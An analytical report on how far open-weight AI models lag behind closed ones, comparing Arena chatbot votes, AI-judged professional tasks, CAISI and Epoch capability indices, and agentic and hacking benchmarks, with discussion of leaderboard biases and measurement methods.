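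Gemma 4 31B was rated 1,452 in April. If its rating hasn't changed, it is 75 points behind Gemini, and voters should prefer Gemini about 61% of the time. By this measure, the best small open models are not far behind the best open models of any size.

Harder prompts correct some misleading results. Gemma 3 27B, the small open model that tied with o3-mini at high effort in 2025 but did far worse on science questions, is still four places above that version of o3-mini on the full board. Gemma is 33 places below it on hard prompts and 36 below on software prompts. But the specialised boards don't generally widen the gap between open and closed models. GLM-5.3-Flash is closer to the top on both than on the full board.

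Since November 2025, Arena has also had a leaderboard for expert prompts, the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specialised knowledge and reasoning. Arena reports that these prompts separate models more sharply. The voters are still visitors, but someone who can write such a prompt probably knows more about the subject than the average voter.

Votes also give an estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. The first closed model with at least Kimi K3's current rating on hard prompts was Claude Opus 4.6, which joined Arena on 6 February 2026. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, which gives a lag of just under six months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the best open models in 2026.

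Small errors in these ratings matter more now because the top rating is rising more slowly. It rose from 1,503 in March to 1,527 in November, a rate of about 36 points a year, compared with 80 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, an error of 20 points shifted the estimated lag by three months, but now it shifts it by almost seven.

News reports seldom make these distinctions. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead in AI. It cited Arena's votes on web-page design, where Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those votes covered only one kind of work, whose results people can judge at a glance.

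### Private tests and unequal data

The best-known criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 2 million comparisons involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the board, and they say the company's experience with Arena led to the study.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few companies could test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under code names and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4, and Google privately tested 10 between January and March. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

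Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if no version is better than the others, because each score depends partly on luck. If the scores follow a bell curve, then

expected best score = average score + c × spread

where the spread is the standard deviation of the versions' scores. The factor c is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 1.9 for 20 and 2.0 for 27. With a spread of 20 points, a company that tested 27 versions could expect its best score to be about 40 points above the average.

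Singh and colleagues give two estimates of the gain from their simulation, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. By the formula above, the first estimate requires a spread of 65 points and the second requires 27.

Their tests on Arena itself fit the smaller estimate better. They submitted two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Those scores suggest a spread of about 27 points, though two scores are very little evidence. They also submitted one 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069. The error margins were about 20 points, so this difference was probably chance, yet four other models ranked between the two copies.

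Part of the gain from private testing fades once the model is public, because new votes gradually replace the lucky ones. Since September 2025, Arena has marked scores from anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. But a version that visitors actually prefer keeps its advantage, even if it's no more capable.

Companies also got different amounts of data from Arena. Companies that serve their own models receive every prompt visitors send to those models, while developers whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data on their models. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The paper's figures imply that about 119 closed models received 61.4%, so the average closed model got about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight one, a smaller difference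 than the company shares suggest.

This data helps because visitors repeat themselves. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures of data. They then compared it with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
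|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain of about 200 rating points, while the model's academic knowledge didn't improve. The researchers call this a conservative estimate, since large companies have more Arena data. But an AI judge produced the win rates, and a frontier model that has already learned from millions of conversations would probably gain less than a small model did. The experiment shows that Arena data can raise a chat score without improving knowledge, but not how many points any company on the board has gained.

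### Does this favour open or closed models?

If closed models gained more from private tests and extra data, the gap in votes between closed and open models is wider than the gap in ability. An AI judge that misses a small model's mistakes has the opposite effect, making the gap look too narrow.

But the company with the most private tests was Meta, which was preparing an open-weight release. In April 2025 it announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score that put it in second place. That score came from an experimental version tuned for chat. The weights released for download were different, and that version came 32nd. A lag calculated from the first score would have suggested that open models had almost caught up.

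Arena responded by changing its policies and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to voters. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later acknowledged that the released model lacked this tuning. Willison's *25 posts tagged "chatbot-arena"* quotes the same interview, in which Zuckerberg complained that such benchmarks are often skewed towards uses that ordinary people don't have. Llama 4 Maverick is now 260th on Arena, 49 places below the much smaller Gemma 3 27B.

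The advantage therefore went to large companies more than to closed models. Google, which makes the open Gemma models, received a fifth of Arena's data, and this may help explain why Gemma 3 27B did so much better in chat than on harder tests. Moonshot and Z.AI now make some of the best open models, but Singh and colleagues don't name them among the main beneficiaries, so Arena's ratings may well understate how good their models are compared with Google's. If better access accounted for 20 points of Gemini 4 Carbon's 31-point lead over Kimi K3, the real lead would be 11 points.

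Arena also stops showing some models to voters, which makes older open models' ratings less reliable, though not clearly too high or too low. It had stopped showing about 88% of open-weight models, compared with 80% of closed ones. A model that no longer gets votes keeps a rating based on the prompts of its time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. An old model that was good at Russian, for example, would have no chance to benefit from this shift.

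Arena defends testing before release by arguing that companies try out many versions anyway, and that its site lets the public take part. That's a reasonable argument for the tests, but it doesn't justify publishing only the best score. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to comparisons that appear often, so showing some models more frequently should distort the ratings less, but the companies behind those models still receive more data. Arena also sells evaluations to AI developers, so it has a reason to keep the largest ones happy.

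### Expert raters on professional work

A visitor who votes on a legal memo may not know whether it's correct. OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) therefore used experienced professionals as raters. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in nine industries. In one task, an audio technician draws a one-page stage plan for a touring band. A professional compares the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

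GDPval's first results suggested that frontier models were approaching the quality of expert work. But OpenAI tested only closed models, so the expert ratings don't measure the gap between open and closed models.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* does include open models, with an AI judge in place of the experts. Each model can use a command line and browse the web to produce its documents. The judge then compares two models' work without knowing which models made it, and the verdicts become Elo-style ratings. An earlier version used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The ranking from late November 2026 looks very different from Arena's:

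| | GDPval-AA | Arena, all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 1,866 | 1,507 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 1,856 | 1,493 or less |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 1,830 | 1,502 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (closed) | 1,733 | 1,527 |

On GDPval-AA, Kimi K3.1 Pro is only 10 points behind the leader, well within the error margins of about 26 points. It is also 123 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads Arena, so the judge should prefer Kimi's work about 67 times in 100. The open-closed gap is therefore smaller on the AI-judged professional tasks than in people's chat votes. (Claude Opus 5.5 ran at a higher effort setting on GDPval-AA than on Arena, so its two ratings are not quite comparable.)

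Kimi may really be that good at office work, or the judge may miss faults that a professional would notice. It's hard to tell which without experts' ratings of the same documents. The best available evidence comes from OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, which agreed with experts about 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time. By that measure, the grader was nearly as good as one more expert. But an AI judge repeats the same bias on every task, while the errors of individual experts partly cancel out when many of them vote.

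GDPval-AA's ratings are also hard to compare over time. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, version 2 used human professionals' work to set the scale. Version 2.1 instead fixes one open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. In June, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,890, which is higher than any model's rating in November, but the newer models aren't necessarily worse.

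### How much human work an AI judge can save

A natural compromise is to have experts check a sample of the answers and an AI judge mark the rest. The sample shows how far the judge's marks are off, and this can then be used to correct them:

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + (experts' average − judge's average on the sample)

The better the judge's marks match the experts', the smaller the sample can be. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of marks and the correction has the best possible weight, then

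expert labels needed with the judge ÷ expert labels needed without it = 1 − ρ²

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on this saving. If the judge assesses the model's answers correctly no more often than the model answers correctly, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

Suppose a frontier model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the judge marks 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong answers correctly. Then ρ² is about 0.26, and a study that needed 1,000 expert labels without the judge needs about 735 with it. Now suppose a small open model gets 50% right, and the judge marks 95% of its answers correctly because its mistakes are easier to spot. Then ρ² is 0.81, and the same study needs about 190 labels.

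AI judges are therefore much more useful for evaluating weak models than frontier models. Measuring the gap requires scoring both, so experts have to spend most of their effort on the frontier models.

Public leaderboards usually skip the expert sample, so the judge's errors stay in the scores. In the example, the judge would give the frontier model 68% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%) and the small model 50%. The true gap of 30 points would shrink to 18.

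The limit doesn't apply if the judge has help that makes it more accurate than the model. Tests for a program, a reference answer or a list of precise criteria can provide this help.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI judges apply such criteria. For the study, 38 professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 80 tasks, each calling for a report of several pages. They listed about 15 to 60 criteria for each task, such as whether a report on a vaccine fund mentions a particular risk to its credit rating. Only 3% of the criteria concerned style. The professionals then checked reports by o3, Grok 4 and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 against every criterion.

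Experts agreed closely on these yes-or-no questions. When two more experts rechecked 1,127 of the verdicts, their agreement was 0.912 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts seem to agree much more easily on whether a report meets a criterion than on which of two reports is better.

The AI judges were less reliable. Wang and colleagues scored each judge as follows:

judge's score = agreement with the experts − difference in bias between models

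The first term is macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and has a maximum of 100. The second is a penalty for favouritism. For example, a judge loses 6 points if it credits o3 with meeting 5 percentage points more criteria than the experts do, and DeepSeek-R1 with 1 point fewer. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 78.2, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120B scored 1.5 points lower at about 1% of the cost.

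More reasoning generally brought the judges closer to the experts, but it also tended to increase their bias towards o3's reports. Such a bias towards a closed model would make the open-closed gap look too wide. ProfBench differs in this respect from the chat experiments in which judges overlooked small models' mistakes.

The criteria can also favour a model. Wang and colleagues criticise DeepResearch-Bench, a set of research tasks for which Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both the criteria and the reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned more than 97% of the possible marks, far ahead of every other model.

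## How far behind are the best open models on reasoning tests and held-out tests?

Scores on tests with checkable answers don't depend on what a voter or an AI judge likes, so several groups have used these tests to estimate the lag directly. For the best open models of 2026, whatever their size, the estimates range from about two months to ten. Most of that spread comes from the choice of tests and the method for converting scores into months of lag.

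### How to compute a lag

The simplest method divides a test's scale into steps, for example one every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a step and the first open model reaching it. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, was released on 12 September 2024 and was the first model to reach several steps on various tests. The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 reached some of those steps on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months.

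That figure could describe either September 2024 or January 2025. A backward-looking lag is assigned to the date when the open model caught up, and gives the age of the performance it matched. A forward-looking lag is assigned to the closed model's release date, and gives the time open models then needed to catch up. Someone worried about an ability that appeared last month needs the forward-looking lag, but nobody can measure it until open models catch up.

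Leaving out the steps that open models have not yet reached makes recent lags look too short. Suppose a closed model reaches five steps in January, and open models will reach them 3, 5, 8, 12 and 15 months later. The average lag is 8.6 months, but an average taken in July would include only the first two steps and come to 4 months.

Backward-looking lags avoid this bias because each one enters the data only when it is complete. But if open models stop improving, no new lags enter the data. Raschka's second figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro avoids this problem because it counts back from the current date, so it keeps growing until a better open model appears.

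Luck also affects the method, because scores are partly chance and the first model to reach a given score has often been lucky. Most tests include more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances of an early lucky result, which makes the open models' lag look longer.

### Seventeen benchmarks, public and private

The 2026 analysis used this method on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, which yielded about 110 backward-looking lags. It estimated that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has since grown on both kinds of test.

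Few of the tests had scores for every important model. The researchers dropped a lag if a missing model would probably have changed it. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these decisions, and the researchers overruled it in some cases, always to include more data. Developers also reported many of the older public scores themselves, under varying conditions.

Several problems could have made the lag on private tests look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, people who run these tests often use other hosting companies instead of the Chinese developers' own servers. If a host has set up an open model slightly wrong, the model scores lower than it should. Some closed developers may also have had an advantage, because OpenAI had access to questions from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI's puzzles pass through the developers' servers during testing.

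The effect of keeping a test private is also hard to separate from the effect of its subject. All three tests that the analysis classed as reasoning were private, and open models had the longest lag in that category. They might be further behind on these tests because nobody could train on the questions, or because they are worse at that kind of reasoning.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran its own comparison when DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. It used nine tests in five subjects and committed itself to the list in advance, so it could not drop tests whose results it disliked. The percentages are shares of tasks solved:

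| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
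| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall rating | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

On six of the nine tests, DeepSeek was within seven points of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier. On the other three it was 33 to 39 points behind. DeepSeek beat Claude Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

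An earlier open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, showed a similar pattern to DeepSeek. When CAISI tested it in November 2025, it trailed GPT-5 by half a point on MMLU-Pro, 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 15 points on CVE-Bench, another hacking test.

CAISI combined the nine results, along with older tests and models, using item response theory, the method from human testing that estimates ability and difficulty together. CAISI's version is

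chance of solving a task = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally, and the tests within each subject equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test of the nine, so it counted about as much as the three mathematics tests together.

On the published scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek V4 Pro gives

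10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times the odds

These odds apply to a single task, and a test's average score can hide them. GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench and DeepSeek's 44% correspond to odds that differ by a factor of only 4.5. But the same scores could come from a test of 100 tasks in which both models always solve 32 and neither can solve 10. On the remaining 58, the weaker model would succeed 21% of the time and the stronger one 79%, so their odds would differ by a factor of 14.

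CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek reported that, on tests it chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

DeepSeek's own conclusion was more modest than its scores. In its report, quoted by Willison, the company places V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimates that it trails the frontier by about 3 to 6 months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* finds this broadly consistent with other estimates of an American lead of about seven months. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagreed by a few months, less than a comparison of two months with eight would suggest.

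### Why CAISI's points are not Arena points

CAISI and Arena both give models ratings of around a thousand, and both use a 400-point gap to represent a tenfold difference in odds. On Arena, a model rated 400 points higher has ten-to-one odds of having its answer preferred by a voter, while on CAISI's scale it has ten times the other model's odds of solving a task.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led GLM-5, then the top open-weight model on Arena, by 49 points. CAISI put the same Claude model 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is newer than GLM-5. These two leads don't establish that the gap is four times as large on CAISI's tests as in Arena votes.

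Suppose that voters always recognise a correct answer, and choose at random when both answers are right or both are wrong. Then

chance that voters prefer A = 50% + (A's chance of solving − B's chance of solving)/2

A lead of 460 points on CAISI's scale then translates into very different leads on Arena, depending on how hard the prompts are:

| Weaker model's chance of solving | Stronger model's chance | Votes for the stronger model | Lead in Arena points |
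|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 76% | about 196 |
| 50% | 93% | 72% | about 161 |
| 90% | 99% | 55% | about 32 |

Most chatbot prompts resemble the last row. On those prompts, even perfect voters would separate the two models by only 32 points, and real voters miss errors. CAISI's method doesn't shrink the gap in this way, because it estimates how hard each task is. If both models solve an easy task, the result has little effect on the estimated gap between them.

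### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method to a newer open model. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June and was probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. CAISI found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months.

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Claude Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI found it significantly weaker on that test than even Opus 4.6.

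The lag seems to have shrunk from eight months to six between the two assessments, but CAISI also changed the tests. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek had been 33 points behind GPT-5.5, and added ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were within about two points of each other on the seven tests outside hacking that both took. GLM-5.2's clear improvement was in hacking, where its overall level matched Claude Opus 4.6's. The rest of the reduction in the lag may come mainly from the change in tests.

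The next government assessment, by UK AISI / CAISI later in July, tested Kimi K3 only on hacking, so it gives no overall lag that could settle the question. For this large open model, human votes implied a longer lag than an index of tests did. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, compared with just under six months in Arena's votes on hard prompts.

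### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines around 40 benchmarks into one scale with a statistical model similar in spirit to CAISI's, according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 (150) and GPT-5.5 (158).

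For each day, Epoch finds the best open model available and the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resamples the benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. An open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch instead requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag grows from four months to six.

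The choice of rule affects whether Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, counts as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from November 2025. Kimi K2.6's best estimate was 151.6, a little above GPT-5 and a little below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5. It had not caught up under the stricter rule, but it probably had under the main rule, since the uncertainty on both scores is several times larger than the difference between them.

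The main rule also produces a shorter lag when the data are noisier, because a model with a less certain score passes the 5% test more easily. The six-month figure seems a better estimate of when an open model has probably reached a closed model's level, while the four-month figure is closer to the earliest date the two could plausibly have been equal.

Epoch AI says it may understate the gap because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models. Its earlier estimate, an average gap of three months and about 7 points, covered January 2023 to October 2025. The lag may have grown a little since then, but a one-month difference is small compared with the effect of changing the rule.

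### Why the estimates differ

The same models can be close to the frontier or far behind it, depending on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and looks for the earliest closed model with the same score:

| Open model | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag according to CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | about 8 months |
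| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | about 6 months |

The two methods even disagree about which model was further behind, and statistical error can't account for this. CAISI's rating for DeepSeek is uncertain by 28 points either way. The frontier gained roughly 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month, so the uncertainty amounts to about two weeks either way.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how much can depend on a single index. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through the lags on the Artificial Analysis index, and it reached zero on that date. The same calculation on 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis gave an average lag that stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's count for the best open model was 93 days.

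In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60% of it. The gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Kimi's weights came out eight days later. The best open models that people could already download were 26 points behind the leader.

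Secrecy probably explains only part of that change. Kimi K3.1 Pro was furthest behind on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks. Artificial Analysis does not describe either as private. The update also dropped GDPval-AA, the professional tasks with an AI judge, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro was almost level with the leader. CAISI's results also suggest that secrecy is not the whole explanation, because its hacking challenges are public but showed the widest gap of all nine tests.

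A test's difficulty also affects how large the gap looks. Many well-known public tests are old enough that all the leading models have nearly perfect scores. When DeepSeek scores 96% on a mathematics test, no rival can be more than four points ahead, however much stronger it is. Private tests are often newer and harder, so part of what looks like an effect of secrecy may be an effect of difficulty.

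The estimated lag also depends heavily on which closed model it is measured from. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran their own tests on models from three periods and measured how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. Matching o1-preview took 8.5 months, twice the 4.3 months that the threshold method gives. DeepSeek-R1 scored 12 points below o1-preview on these tests, and only an updated version in May 2025 closed the gap.

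The latest period begins with Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models are catching up about twice as fast in each new period. The 17-benchmark analysis found the opposite trend, and *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes CAISI's result as a widening gap.

Both trends can be real, because open models may need less time to match the first model of a new generation while the closed frontier advances even faster. When Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The two methods agree on GLM-5.2 when both compare it with GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues found that it passed GPT-5.2 after six months, and so did CAISI.

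Lags can be measured more precisely when closed models are released more often. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a leading model every 51 days on average in the latest period, compared with every 213 days in the first. Even now, a one-month difference in lag between two open models may only reflect the release dates of the closed models.

All these lags are measured from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had it for months. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, so the lag of an open model that matched it would be seven months longer if measured from the end of training. That longer lag is the relevant figure for comparing laboratories, but the release date is the better starting point for measuring how fast an ability spreads to the public.

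CAISI's headline figure also compares countries. Its trend lines track the best American and the best Chinese models, whether or not their weights are open. So far this has made little difference, because the leading Chinese models that CAISI assessed were open-weight. If Chinese companies kept their best models closed, the gap between countries would differ from the gap between closed and open models.

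### Do the harder tests overstate the lag?

CAISI's choice of subjects is open to criticism. In its assessment of DeepSeek, ARC-AGI-2 was the only test for one subject. Shortly before that assessment, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that ARC-AGI-2 is one of a few unusual tests on which open models are very far behind, and that they are unexpectedly strong on many others. A different but equally reasonable choice could have produced a shorter lag.

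The statistical method also has weaknesses. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that psychologists developed it for many people answering relatively few questions. AI tests usually have few models and many questions, and the models' abilities may cluster. CAISI's fit for DeepSeek used 35 models. The formula in that fit also gives each model a single ability, so a model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at unfamiliar puzzles gets a rating in between that describes neither skill well.

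The software around a model can change its score too. In tests that require many steps, CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent, a program that lets the model reason, use a tool, read the result and continue. It also limited how much text each model could process:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × distinct input + 0.02 × total input

CAISI limited models to 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and a million on PortBench and the hacking challenges. For example, a model uses 465,000 weighted tokens if it writes 150,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 500,000 are new and the rest are earlier text it rereads at each step. A model that needs long reasoning to reach the right answer may reach the limit before it finishes. CAISI says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for reasons like this.

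These conditions don't necessarily favour closed models. CAISI tests Anthropic's models with a simple agent instead of the agent software Anthropic sells with them. Cloutier and colleagues write that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but that they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the products around it.

The set-up also can't easily explain the result on PortBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 34 points behind GPT-5.5 there, but only seven points behind on SWE-bench Verified, which was run with the same agent and hosting and half the token limit. A faulty set-up would have had to lower its score on one kind of programming task far more than on the other. More likely, DeepSeek V4 Pro is much better at familiar tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified.

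Bad hosting is less likely to explain CAISI's results than those of some private tests. CAISI downloaded the open models' weights and ran them on servers it controlled. To check for mistakes, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. It ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its customers. CAISI reproduced GLM-5.2's published scores on two tests. But short science and mathematics questions might not reveal a fault that appears only after hours of work with tools.

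Small details in the instructions also affect scores. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt from Z.ai that specifies the format of its mathematics answers. Without the prompt, its scores were 5 to 10% lower, a drop larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on any of the three mathematics tests. An evaluator who didn't know about the prompt would have reported a gap caused mostly by formatting.

The amount of reasoning a model may do has an even larger effect. On the new Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its maximum effort setting and 35 at its low setting, which cost about a tenth as much per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, so the best closed model is ahead only if its user pays for the extra reasoning. The maximum setting is the right one to compare for someone tracking dangerous abilities, since it shows what the frontier can do, but an ordinary customer might see no gap.

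Even the harder tests may understate the lag. Lambert argues that Chinese developers can keep up wherever a skill can be practised in an artificial training environment. Leading American companies pay very high prices for such environments, and other laboratories buy them later at a steep discount. Catching up is harder in law, accounting and health care, because the data are more private and the work often depends on specialised software. The researchers who compared the 17 benchmarks also suspect that the gap is larger on real work than on private tests, since closed companies learn from more business customers.

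Lambert acknowledges that there is very little evidence on these newer kinds of work, and the researchers who used 17 benchmarks call their own view speculation. The tests do show that a lag of two or three months holds mainly for skills that open developers have had the chance to practise. For unfamiliar puzzles and programming tasks that no developer has seen, six months or more is a better estimate.

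## How far behind are open models on agentic work and cyber tasks?

Many of the tests used to measure these lags require only a single answer. An agent that rebuilds a program or moves through a company network has to get dozens of actions right, and a good score on single answers is weak evidence that it can.

### Why small differences grow over long tasks

Suppose that a task has n steps, that a failure at any step ruins it, and that every step has the same chance of success whatever happened before. Then

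chance of finishing = (chance of success per step)ⁿ

For two made-up models, this gives:

| Steps in the task | Model with 99% success per step | Model with 97% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 32 | 72% | 38% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |

On a single step, even a judge who never missed a mistake would prefer the better model only 51 times in 100, a lead of 7 rating points that most leaderboards would treat as a tie. On a task of 100 steps, the better model finishes more than seven times as often. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, compared with only 23 for the other model.

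This calculation's weak point is its assumption that steps are independent and every error is fatal. An agent that sees an error message can try something else. If the 97% model noticed and repaired four out of five mistakes, only 0.6% of its steps would leave an unrepaired error, and it would finish 55% of the 100-step tasks, compared with 37% for a more accurate model that never repairs its mistakes.

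Open models seem to be getting better at long hacking challenges. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, ran two large open models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, on the same set. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 often managed the early stages but solved none of the challenges, while Kimi K3 was substantially more reliable and recovered from failed approaches.

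Failures also cluster on particular tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random slips, most of these tasks would have had mixed results.

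The forum user louismegatron calculated from METR's data that Chinese open models could match the best Western ones at a lower total cost if people ran them twice. The calculation treats each attempt as independent, so a model that succeeds half the time would succeed at least once in two attempts 75% of the time. With a pattern like GPT-5's, the second attempt raises the figure only from 50% to 58%, and no number of attempts gets it above 67%. Anyone running a model twice also needs a way to tell which attempt worked.

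### METR's time horizons

METR's main measure is the time horizon. It pays professionals to do each task and records how long they take, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate:

50% time horizon = the human working time at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%

A two-hour horizon means that the model has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a newly hired expert two hours, not that the model itself works for two hours. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

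In June 2025, METR published results for six open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which it had run eight times on each of 131 tasks. It concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. A reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?* gives METR's later figure for Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. The lags below run from the first closed model in METR's June 2025 data with an equal or longer horizon:

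| Open-weight model | 50% time horizon | First closed model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 5 minutes | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 18 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 27 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) | 31 minutes | o1 (December 2024) | 6 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 58 minutes | o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | 7 months |

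The margins of error are wide. DeepSeek-R1-0528's horizon could be from 13 to 64 minutes. METR also spent only about one working day getting the best performance out of each model, less than it had for some earlier models, so the open models may be somewhat better than they look.

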